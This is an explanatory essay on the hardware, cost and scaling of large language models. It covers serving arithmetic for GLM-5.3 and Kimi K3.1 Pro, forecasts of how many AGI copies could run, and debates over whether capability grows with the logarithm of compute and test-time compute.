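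H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a realistic installation has two servers, with 16 chips and 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Loading the parameters leaves 527 gigabytes, enough for nearly 600 copies with contexts of 20,000 tokens. Even if every step had to fetch the entire contents of memory, it would take 22 milliseconds, and each copy would write 45 tokens a second. The arithmetic would use 13% of the chips' rated 16-bit speed. A real installation would be somewhat slower, because chips wait for one another and some experts get more work than others. Sharing the hardware among so many copies still lowers its cost per copy from $400,000 to around $1,100.

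Longer contexts sharply reduce the number of copies that fit. At GLM-5.3's maximum of a million tokens, each copy needs 45 gigabytes, so the same 16 chips have room for 11. Each token also takes about three times as much arithmetic as at the start of a text, even with a shortcut that Zhipu AI says cuts the work per token by a factor of 2.9 at that length.

Operators can also make each copy faster. The extra layer in GLM-5.3 drafts the next few tokens with little compute, and the full model checks them all in one pass. In Zhipu AI's tests of GLM-5.2, which has the same base model, each pass yielded about 5.5 tokens on average, so the bandwidth limits above apply to passes and not strictly to tokens. Smaller batches also speed up each copy, but the hardware can then run fewer of them. Customers can buy speed too. Moonshot AI offers a version of its newest model that runs two to three times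 as fast as the standard one, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

### Smaller and larger models

LLaMA-3 8B, a small model Meta released in 2024, falls well short of a professional at most work. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 8 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a gaming graphics card. An RTX 4090 could read all 8 gigabytes from memory 125 times a second, so one card can run the model fast enough that most customers wouldn't notice any extra speed.

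Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October 2026, is at the other end. Moonshot AI's official download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. The model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters and stores most of its parameters in four bits each, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP/s at 50 tokens a second | Memory for parameters | H100s to hold them |
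|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 8 × 10¹¹ | 8 GB | 1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 18 billion | 1.8 × 10¹² | 320 GB | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 4 × 10¹² | 753 GB | 10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 10¹³ | 1,400 GB | 18 |

GLM-5.3 needs five times as much arithmetic as LLaMA-3 8B and 94 times as much memory. Sparse models gain ability mostly by adding memory, which favours anyone who can spread the cost over hundreds of copies. Moonshot AI recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 chips, although 18 are enough to hold its parameters. Hardware requirements can also fall quickly. The cloud provider Vultr describes GLM-5.3-Flash as better than GLM-5.2, which has more than twice as many active parameters.

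All four models need much less arithmetic than Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 50 tokens a second, GLM-5.3 uses a 250th of that estimate. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses a hundredth, or 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is the bottom of Byrnes's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. This would count against Carlsmith's figure only if the models could do everything a professional does. If GLM-5.3 had to write 250 times as many tokens to match a person's work, it would need as much arithmetic as Carlsmith estimates for the brain.

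GLM-5.3 takes up 7.5 times the 100 gigabytes of memory that Byrnes allows for human knowledge, but about a hundredth of the lowest estimate of what the brain's synapses could store.

### How many copies could run at once?

*Counting AGIs* estimates the available compute and the compute each AGI needs, then divides the first by the second to get the number of copies that could run. The paper focuses mainly on a future where AI reaches human level and stays there for some years, perhaps because governments halt development or a war cuts off the supply of chips. In that case, the number of copies would largely determine how much the economy changed.

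Like Davidson, they infer the available compute from the training run, which they assume lasts 100 days. They use Epoch AI's projection that the largest possible run in 2030 will take 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which implies 2.2 × 10²² FLOP/s. They also assume that the company has about the same number of additional chips reserved for further training. If it stopped training and used those chips to run AIs, the AI population would double.

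The paper uses four approaches to estimate the compute that one AGI needs. The table applies each to 2030, assuming ten tokens a second per AGI where the approach counts tokens.

| Assumption about running an AGI | AGIs in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Compute per token grows in proportion to training compute, from GPT-3's level | 10,000 |
| Each AGI needs as much as a brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 22 million |
| A model with 100 times GPT-4's parameters runs on 102 million H100-equivalents | 26 million |
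| Compute per token stays at GPT-4's level | 8 billion |

The first approach gives about the same answer for every year, because the compute available and the compute per token grow together. The authors found it the hardest to justify. It implies that a 2030 model would take 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per token, a few million times as much as GLM-5.3 does.

The chip-based approach starts from an estimate that an H100 can produce 256 GPT-4 tokens a second, which already accounts for limited bandwidth, and divides that rate by 100 for the larger model. If future chips use their bandwidth better, the result rises to 87 million.

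The last approach starts from OpenAI's traffic in 2024. It assumes 26 million daily users, each making 15 queries a day and getting 2,000 tokens per answer. That makes 9 million tokens a second, or the output of 900,000 people at Davidson's rate. The approach then scales this up by the growth in training runs. Aschenbrenner defended the assumption of flat costs by pointing out that OpenAI charged less for GPT-4 in 2024 than it had for GPT-3 at its release. He expected better algorithms to cancel the rise in cost that the square-root rule predicts.

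Open-weight models released since then support Aschenbrenner's view. GLM-5 took about 22 times as much training compute as GPT-3 and is a far better model, yet it uses less than a quarter of GPT-3's 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Compute per token would have risen 22-fold if it had grown in proportion to training compute, and nearly fivefold under the square-root rule. The evidence is partial, because companies that keep their models' sizes secret may run much larger ones, but it makes the lowest estimate in the table very unlikely.

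The formula can also be applied to today's models. If Zhipu AI trained GLM-5 in 100 days, its cluster sustained about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At the same efficiency, that cluster could run a million copies of GLM-5 at ten tokens a second each.

*Counting AGIs* concludes that, across different years and reading speeds, the first AGIs would number between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions, with most methods pointing to the higher end. A simple average of all its estimates is 2.8 billion, but dropping the ten highest and ten lowest cuts the average to 61 million. The average is a poor guide to the likely number because a few extreme values change it so much.

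### A million fast copies

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from April 2025, makes the same kind of calculation for one company at the end of 2027. It projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million, with the leading company using 15% to 20% of them. That company uses 6% of its compute, about a million H100-equivalents, to run AI researchers. Running more of them would help little, because they wouldn't have enough chips for their experiments. The company's best model at that point needs 2 trillion active parameters, down from 10 trillion early in the year, because the AI researchers have found much more efficient methods.

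The forecast's summary gives a million copies, each writing 500 words a second, or 50 times an assumed human thinking speed of ten words a second. Its detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, about 32 times human speed, so the total output is less than half of that in the summary.

The forecast illustrates the tradeoff between the number of copies and their speed with a hypothetical chip that the company has designed for running models. The chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory and the bandwidth of 200 H100s. A model with 10 trillion parameters at four bits each takes up 5 terabytes, which leaves room on one chip for 440 contexts of 20,000 tokens. Each step fetches 16 terabytes in 22 milliseconds, so a thousand chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second. If the company instead spread each model over ten chips and ran only ten copies on each group, it would have 1,000 copies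 writing 1,350 tokens a second each. The copies would be 30 times faster, but total output would fall by a factor of 15.

This calculation accounts for bandwidth but not arithmetic. Running the 440,000 copies would take 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the full rated 4-bit speed of a thousand of these chips. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5% to 30% of their rated speed when running models, so 440,000 is probably several times too high. For the smaller model of late 2027, the 600,000 copies in the table would take about a quarter of the rated 4-bit speed, which is plausible, but the million in the summary would take two-thirds, which is above Epoch AI's range.

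So far the forecast has been about right on the number of chips. It predicted that the leading company would be using about 1.6 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025 is 1.7 million. It predicted that about 30% of them, or 490,000, would serve customers, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was running its models on 480,000 that autumn. Kimi K3 also supports the assumption that models would run on 4-bit numbers.

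Model sizes are harder to judge. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 1% of the 10 trillion active parameters forecast for early 2027. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the forecast converts sparse models into dense ones with the same serving cost, and the largest closed models may be bigger than Kimi. If leading models stay smaller, the same chips could run more copies than forecast.

The forecast also implies that superintelligence needs less computation than Carlsmith estimated for a brain. Running a model with 2 trillion active parameters at human thinking speed takes about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a twentieth of his figure. This estimate depends on the expected efficiency gains, and the forecast describes its section on how the company would use its compute as a best guess.

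### From tokens to finished work

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many companies' models, counted 164 trillion tokens in one week of October 2026 (刘, 2026, *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新*). That is 270 million tokens a second, 30 times what *Counting AGIs* estimated for OpenAI two years earlier. At ten tokens a second per person, it would equal the nonstop output of 27 million people. Part of the total is probably text that the models read, and even the text they wrote does not amount to the finished work of millions of people.

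*Counting AGIs* adjusts for models that need more tokens than a person to do the same work, using a number it calls capabilities per token. If a model has to write 1,000 tokens where a person would need one, its capabilities per token are 0.001, and the estimated AGI population should shrink by a factor of 1,000. The essay's formula multiplies the compute per AGI by this number, which would make the population 1,000 times larger. Dividing by it gives the intended result. Most of the essay's population estimates stay in the tens or hundreds of thousands or higher even after a large correction.

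Much of the extra text is reasoning that the model writes before it acts or answers. Users cannot turn this reasoning off in GLM-5.3. On Zhipu AI's private test of coding tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 31.4% at its "high" setting and wrote about 50,000 tokens per task. That takes 17 minutes at 50 tokens a second. At the "max" setting, it wrote 75,000 tokens per task and scored 34.5%. The earlier GLM-5.2 wrote 96,000 and scored 23.4%, so writing more tokens does not reliably mean a higher score, even within one family of models.

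At LM Studio's price of $4.40 per million output tokens, a GLM-5.3 attempt at the "high" setting costs $0.22. If the score is the share of tasks solved, that comes to $0.70 per solved task, including the cost of failed attempts. At "max", the average cost per solved task rises to $0.96, but each additional task solved compared with "high" costs about $3.50.

An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools along the way, must also reread its context at every step. An agent that takes 100 steps with an average context of 50,000 tokens reads 5 million tokens. Reading takes less chip time per token than writing, because the chips can process many tokens of a text at once and fetch the parameters only once for all of them. LM Studio charges $1.40 per million tokens read, or $0.14 if its servers still have the numbers computed in the previous step. Even at the lower price,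 the reading costs $0.70, three times as much as the writing.

Using teams of agents adds more computation. In one of Moonshot AI's own tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro built a simulated human that could walk for 11.2 seconds. The work took 167 separate assignments and 420 independent reviews, or about 2.5 reviews per assignment.

Cost per task is therefore more informative than tokens per second. If GLM-5.3 read as much on each coding task as in the 100-step example, an attempt would cost $0.92 and a solved task about $2.90. At the $100 an hour that AI Impacts assumed for a person, $2.90 pays for less than two minutes of work. The tasks in Zhipu AI's test are set in complex development environments, so a programmer would probably need longer than that to solve one.

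The same $100 that pays a person for an hour buys 23 million tokens of output from GLM-5.3, or nearly 7 million from Kimi K3 at Moonshot AI's price of $15 per million. By Davidson's measure, a person produces 36,000 tokens an hour. GLM-5.3 could therefore use about 630 times as many tokens as a person for the same work, and Kimi K3 about 185 times as many, before the output alone cost as much as the person's wage.

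When work can't be checked automatically, the price of tokens may matter little. If a person needs six minutes to check each of GLM-5.3's coding attempts, each check costs $10, while each attempt costs less than $1. At about three attempts per success, a solved task would cost more than $30, nearly all of it wages.

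## Does capability grow with the logarithm of compute?

The prices and chip counts so far apply to models of a given ability. What a better model would need depends on how ability grows with compute, and many researchers think it grows only with the logarithm. In symbols,

S = a + b log₁₀(C)

where S is a capability score, C is compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to data. The logarithm counts factors of ten, so every tenfold increase in compute adds b points. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP adds no more than going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ did, although it takes ten times as much compute.

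Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the best-known version of this claim in *Three Observations* (2025), writing that the intelligence of an AI model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If he is right, exponential growth in compute produces only a steady rise in intelligence. He counted data and inference compute among the resources, but most of the evidence concerns training compute.

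### How a power law comes to look logarithmic

The scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 are power laws for pretraining loss. When a developer picks the best model size for each compute budget C, loss falls roughly as C^(−0.05). Later researchers usually apply such a law to the reducible loss, which is the loss minus E, the error of an ideal model.

With that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

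With each tenfold increase in compute, a power law removes a fixed percentage of the loss, while a logarithm would remove a fixed amount. The two are hard to tell apart over a limited range. If each tenfold increase removes 11% of the loss, three of them reduce a loss of 1 to 0.89, 0.79 and 0.71, in steps of 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09. These points lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The difference shows only over a much longer range, where the tenth tenfold increase would remove just 0.04. GPT-2 and GPT-4 are less than four orders of magnitude apart in compute.

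If L = kC^(−0.05), then −log₁₀(L) = 0.05 log₁₀(C) − log₁₀(k), which has exactly the form of Altman's claim. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore brings the same progress when progress is measured by the logarithm of the loss, but diminishing returns when it is measured by the loss itself.

The exponent depends on whether the fitted curve includes the floor E. Kaplan and colleagues left it out, while Hoffmann and colleagues included it. The Hoffmann exponents for model size and data (0.34 and 0.28) imply that the reducible loss falls roughly as C^(−0.15). Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible loss by 30%, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute, far less than a million times.

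### "The Scaling Paradox"

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the scaling laws show that AI scales badly. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, he points out that both axes of the 2020 charts are logarithmic and cropped to fit the data, so readers can't judge the scaling by how steep the lines look. The axis values show that cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times the compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, as Ord does, compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, data as the 11th power and the number of parameters as the 13th.

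Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as some fixed power of its size, and in practice that power is rarely above 3. Ord found a worse pattern in a chart OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. The model's accuracy on a mathematics exam for strong high-school students rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so each further point of accuracy multiplied the compute needed by a constant factor. He associates such exponential growth in compute with brute force, like trying every possible solution in turn. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each clearly better than the model before, but each took about 70 times as much compute.

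He adds that better algorithms don't change this. If they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third every year, the whole curve shifts, but the next improvement still requires multiplying compute by the same factor as before.

The floor in the 2022 formula of Hoffmann and colleagues weakens part of Ord's case. The total loss can't fall below E however much compute a developer uses, so the curve flattens on axes where a power law would be straight. Ord considers the 2022 results even worse because of this flattening, but measured above the floor, the 2022 formula gives better returns than the 2020 one.

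Ord claims that AI progress has been impressive per year but poor per unit of compute. He doesn't conclude that companies were foolish to scale, since they could afford models thousands of times larger than any before, and the possible rewards included replacing more than half of all human labour. He thinks financial returns might even grow faster than costs.

### The argument from logistic curves

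Loss measures how well a model predicts text, so a law about loss doesn't settle how ability grows. The LessWrong essay *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* (2026) starts from tasks instead. A model's chance of succeeding at a task follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(log₁₀C − d)))

Here d is the logarithm of the compute at which the model succeeds half the time, and s sets how steep the curve is. The chance of success rises from 10% to 90% over 4.4/s orders of magnitude of compute. The essay estimates that on most benchmarks this rise now takes between 0.5 and 2 orders of magnitude, and about 1 on average.

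These curves are symmetrical and similar in width on a logarithmic axis, but lopsided and different in width on an ordinary one. If a model scores 10% with 10²⁴ FLOP and 90% with 10²⁵, it reaches 50% at about 3 × 10²⁴, so going from 50% to 90% takes about three times as much extra compute as going from 10% to 50%. A benchmark on which models reach 10% only at 10²⁶ FLOP would have a curve 100 times as wide on the ordinary axis. The author argues that the logarithmic scale is natural because it gives the simplest description.

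Psychologists use the same curve in item response theory, a way of designing IQ tests. Each question has a difficulty, and the chance that a person answers it correctly follows a logistic curve in that person's ability. For a typical question, that chance rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. Scores calculated this way match ordinary IQ scores closely between about 70 and 145. The author infers that IQ is roughly logarithmic in effective training compute, which would allow a rough conversion between IQ points and orders of magnitude of compute.

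The author admits that the analogy has a gap. Two people 50 IQ points apart cannot differ tenfold in how much computing their brains do, because human brains vary far less than that in size and energy use. Better learning, better inherited starting points or a larger share of neurons devoted to abstract thought might explain the IQ difference, but we can't infer from any of these how ability responds to more computing.

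One commenter objected that benchmark curves have this shape by design. Designers don't release benchmarks that models have already mastered, they choose the difficulty so that the benchmark will last, and scores have to flatten as they approach 100%. On this view, the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving. The author replied that on a linear axis the curves would be lopsided and their widths would grow with compute, so the logarithmic scale still describes them more simply.

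That answers part of the objection, since a ceiling at 100% doesn't force the curves to have similar widths on a logarithmic axis. But the widths range from half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3) to two orders (a factor of 100), so they are not very similar. Test designers also affect the widths by mixing easy and hard questions. A bigger problem is that the author plotted the curves against the date, then relabelled each year as one order of magnitude of effective compute. Anything that grew steadily with time would have fitted equally well. A real test requires models whose compute is known.

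### A capability index

A single benchmark can't follow progress for long, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula resembles the one for test questions:

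score = σ(α(S − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

S is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%.

A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a newer, harder one link the two, so the scale can continue upwards after the old benchmark stops being useful. The scores alone don't determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. Differences between capabilities on this scale are meaningful but ratios are not, as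 with temperatures in Celsius. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, but that doesn't make GPT-5 1.66 times as intelligent.

When they plotted capability against the logarithm of training compute, the points lay roughly along a straight line, even though they had used neither dates nor compute to calculate the index. To separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, they looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Meta had used the same training method for all the models within a family. On average, each tenfold increase in compute added 0.39 units of capability. The increase ranged from 0.28 to 0.46 across the families, each of which contained only four models.

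This is better evidence than the curves of individual benchmarks, because the index has no ceiling. It still doesn't show that ability itself grows with the logarithm of compute, because the logistic formula sets the index's units. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, adding 0.39 to S multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1.5. Ho and colleagues could have reported e^S, which is proportional to those odds, instead of S and predicted every benchmark score equally well. Capability would then have grown as a power of compute.

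Reducing every ability to one number also loses information. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index explains 81% of the variation on average. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the index predicts on a coding test and worse on a test of identifying where photographs were taken. The benchmarks emphasize mathematics and reasoning, so the slope might differ for a skill such as managing people.

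Better algorithms raise the index at least as much as extra compute does. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, and that algorithms alone would have added about 0.30 with compute held fixed. They estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, but depending on the model family, the data are compatible with anything from no fall to a 50-fold fall. Like Ord, they assume that better algorithms leave the slope unchanged. They had too little data to test this assumption, and a method that helped large training runs more than small ones would make the slope steeper.

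More recent models depart even further from a simple relation with physical compute. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4, and at the LLaMA rate, that much extra compute would add less than 0.3 units. GPT-5 was already more than one unit above GPT-4 in 2025.

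Defenders of the logarithmic claim can answer that C should be effective compute, but this makes the claim partly true by definition for today's best models. Nobody has trained an old-style model large enough to match them, so researchers have to calculate the models' effective compute by extending the old curve and assuming that it stays logarithmic.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding progress in AI, and that other techniques mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability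 that the model gave to each correct next token.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. The step from 40% to 47% looks too small to separate GPT-4 from a research mathematician. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

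The figures can't test the logarithmic claim directly, because OpenAI plotted loss against release dates. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. The figures do show that models with the same loss clearly differ in ability.

Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point in his reply to Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a developer rewards the model for solving problems and behaving well. Faisal gives the figures that Kaplan compared, using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index:

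| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic found the same pattern in its Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models, which have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own code, so only the trends are comparable between companies. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capability but no maximum.

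*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. o3 is 0.74 units above GPT-4o on the scale of Ho and colleagues. The same gain would have required about 80 times as much pretraining compute at the average LLaMA rate, and between 40 and nearly 500 times as much at the rates of the individual families.

OpenAI's figures also show little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. But *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that pretraining loss had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as before.

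Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the loss distorted the chart. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, and recent models train more heavily on code, so their loss on this text might fall faster than on other text. GPT-4o also divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for that.

Open-weight models allow a cleaner comparison, since anyone can measure their losses on the same text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested 19 such models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on web pages, code and other writing newer than their training data. He then predicted each model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and its loss before post-training. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models.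 The type of text made little difference, so the emphasis on code is probably not a serious problem. Closed models may behave differently.

None of this refutes Altman's version, because reinforcement learning also takes compute and reasoning models use more of it when they run. o1's exam accuracy rose roughly logarithmically with the compute used for reinforcement learning. But companies seldom publish how much compute each stage took, so outsiders can't fit a single line relating capability to total compute. The figures do show that pretraining compute or loss alone can't predict a model's ability.

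### Measuring ability in hours

The answer changes if ability means the length of the tasks a model can finish. Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced such a measure in 2025. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and found each model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon was about an hour for the best models in March 2025. METR later estimated, from models released since 2024, that the horizon doubles about every 3.5 months. In November 2026, METR reported that the AI abilities most relevant to research and development were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

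Doubling every 3.5 months means 3.4 doublings a year, or roughly tenfold growth. The LessWrong essay estimates that effective compute also grows about tenfold a year. If both figures are right, task length has been growing in proportion to effective compute, without diminishing returns.

This is compatible with the index rising logarithmically. Ho and colleagues compared the two measures and found that a model's index score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon well, with a correlation strong enough to explain 85% of the variation. Their fitted formula for the horizon in minutes is

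T = e^(3.69S − 4.58)

GPT-4's score of S = 1.60 corresponds to a T of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's score of 2.65 to about 3 hours. Adding a fixed amount to S multiplies T by a fixed factor, just as each one-point increase in earthquake magnitude means about 32 times as much energy. Since S rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute, T grows as a power of compute.

The power relating task length to compute is uncertain, with estimates ranging from about 0.5 to 1. The compute slope that Ho and colleagues found in the LLaMA models implies that task length grows as training compute to the power 0.62, so ten times the compute gives tasks about four times as long. METR's 3.5-month doubling time for task length gives a power of about 1 if effective compute grows tenfold a year. Ord cites fourfold annual growth in physical compute. Multiplying that by the sixfold annual gain from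 algorithms that Ho and colleagues estimate gives 24-fold growth in effective compute, which lowers the power to about 0.75. Before 2024, task length doubled every seven months, which gives a power of about 0.5 if effective compute grew tenfold a year.

Exact proportionality therefore depends on a recent trend and a rough guess about effective compute. Epoch AI also found strong evidence that the index and the logarithm of the time horizon have been rising faster, apparently because of reasoning models. Both would have followed straight lines if effective compute had grown at a constant rate and each tenfold increase had added the same amount. So either effective compute began growing faster, or each tenfold increase now adds more than before.

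Long tasks help explain why a small improvement on one measure can look large on another. Suppose a task has many steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. A model that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing one of 693 steps. The second model scores less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps, but it can complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the length of the tasks they can complete may not follow this calculation exactly.

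The shape of future growth thus depends partly on how capability is measured. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind leave open whether capability will grow linearly, exponentially or at some rate in between.

### Value and danger

A user who wants finished work may care more about task length than about the index, but a model's value may not be proportional to either. If a person still has to be present for the last 10% of a job, a model that can do the other 90% may be worth much less than one that can do all of it. In *Three Observations*, Altman argued that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He therefore saw no reason for investment to slow soon, even with logarithmic returns.

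The LessWrong essay agrees that the first systems able to solve a new class of problems would find many easy and valuable ones waiting. But it predicts that those gains will shrink once such systems are common, and says the long-run returns are hard to estimate. A commenter suggested that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns on some tasks and increasing returns on others, and that some tasks are nearly impossible below a certain level of intelligence.

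Danger may also depend on such thresholds. If breaking into a well-defended computer network takes a hundred steps without a mistake, a model that gets 95% of steps right will succeed less than 1% of the time. At 99% it will succeed about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%.

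## How much can a model gain by computing longer on each task?

Developers can often raise such success rates without training a better model by letting the same model compute for longer on each task, which researchers call test-time scaling. They can let the model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, run the task many times and pick one result, or divide the work among several agents. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) separates methods that a model learns in training from methods that programmers build around a finished model. The ability to reason at length comes mostly from training, while taking a vote among many attempts requires no further training.

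These methods use hardware differently. In a chain of reasoning, each token depends on the ones before it, so extra chips do little to speed it up, but the model can notice a mistake and go back. Separate attempts can run side by side and finish in the time of one, but none can build on the others' results. Agents in a team can work on different parts of a job at once, and because each has its own context, together they can handle more material than one context would hold. But they also have to brief and check one another, as in Moonshot AI's walking simulation. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, no team, however large, can finish it more than ten times as fast as one agent.

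### Many attempts

Repeated attempts help most when a program can check the answers, for example by running code against tests. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent try. The chance that it fails 20 tries in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so it has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Ninety tries would raise that to 99%.

Without a checker, the operator can run the model many times and take the most common answer. This works if the model is right on 40% of tries and its mistakes are scattered, because no wrong answer comes up as often. If the model makes the same mistake on half of its tries, running it more times makes that wrong answer more certain to win. At a 5% success rate, the most common answer will usually be wrong.

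Real attempts are less independent than the calculation assumes, because they all come from the same model and share its gaps in knowledge. A 5% average success rate could mean that the model has a 10% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. Twenty attempts would then solve 44% of the problems instead of 64%, and no number of attempts would solve more than half.

Differences in difficulty can also explain why success often rises with the logarithm of the number of tries. If the model had the same chance of solving every problem on each try, raising the share solved from 20% to 80% would take only seven times as many tries. When some problems are hundreds of times harder for the model than others, each tenfold increase in tries lets it solve another group of them.

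### Ord on the o1 chart

In September 2024, OpenAI published two charts of o1's exam accuracy, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to answer. Both charts put compute on a logarithmic axis. Ord criticises them in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), warning that a straight line on such an axis looks like steady progress although the compute required is rising exponentially.

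Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the slopes that Ord later read off the two charts. Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, so each further ten points took about 2.2 times as much compute. Increasing reinforcement learning compute 100-fold raised accuracy only from about 33% to 66%, so each ten points took about four times as much. Ord concluded that matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. He also argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, which costs money every time the model is used.

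Even at that poor rate, scaling up reinforcement learning was an efficient use of compute at first. Ten times as much of it improved results about as much as tripling inference compute, and a developer has to do the training only once. A tenfold increase raises a model's total training compute by just 9% if reinforcement learning makes up 1% of that total, but multiplies it by 5.5 if reinforcement learning makes up half.

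Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely through longer outputs, but doubts the factor of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and each chart had only a few points. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the cost. In a later comparison at much smaller scale, one training method gained more than twice as much as another from each tenfold increase in compute.

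Ord also asked whether o1 did better than brute force. He compared its results with those in *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper that ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best result. Those curves were also roughly straight between 20% and 80%, so the shape alone couldn't show whether o1 was better, though he guessed that it was. He wrote that a steeper line or a higher plateau would be more convincing progress.

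Ord's example of a misleading comparison was o3, o1's successor, on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. o3's top score of 88% was far above o1's 32%, but the version of o3 that achieved it used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1. It cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. Ord expected costs to fall about fourfold a year, which would close that gap in five years.

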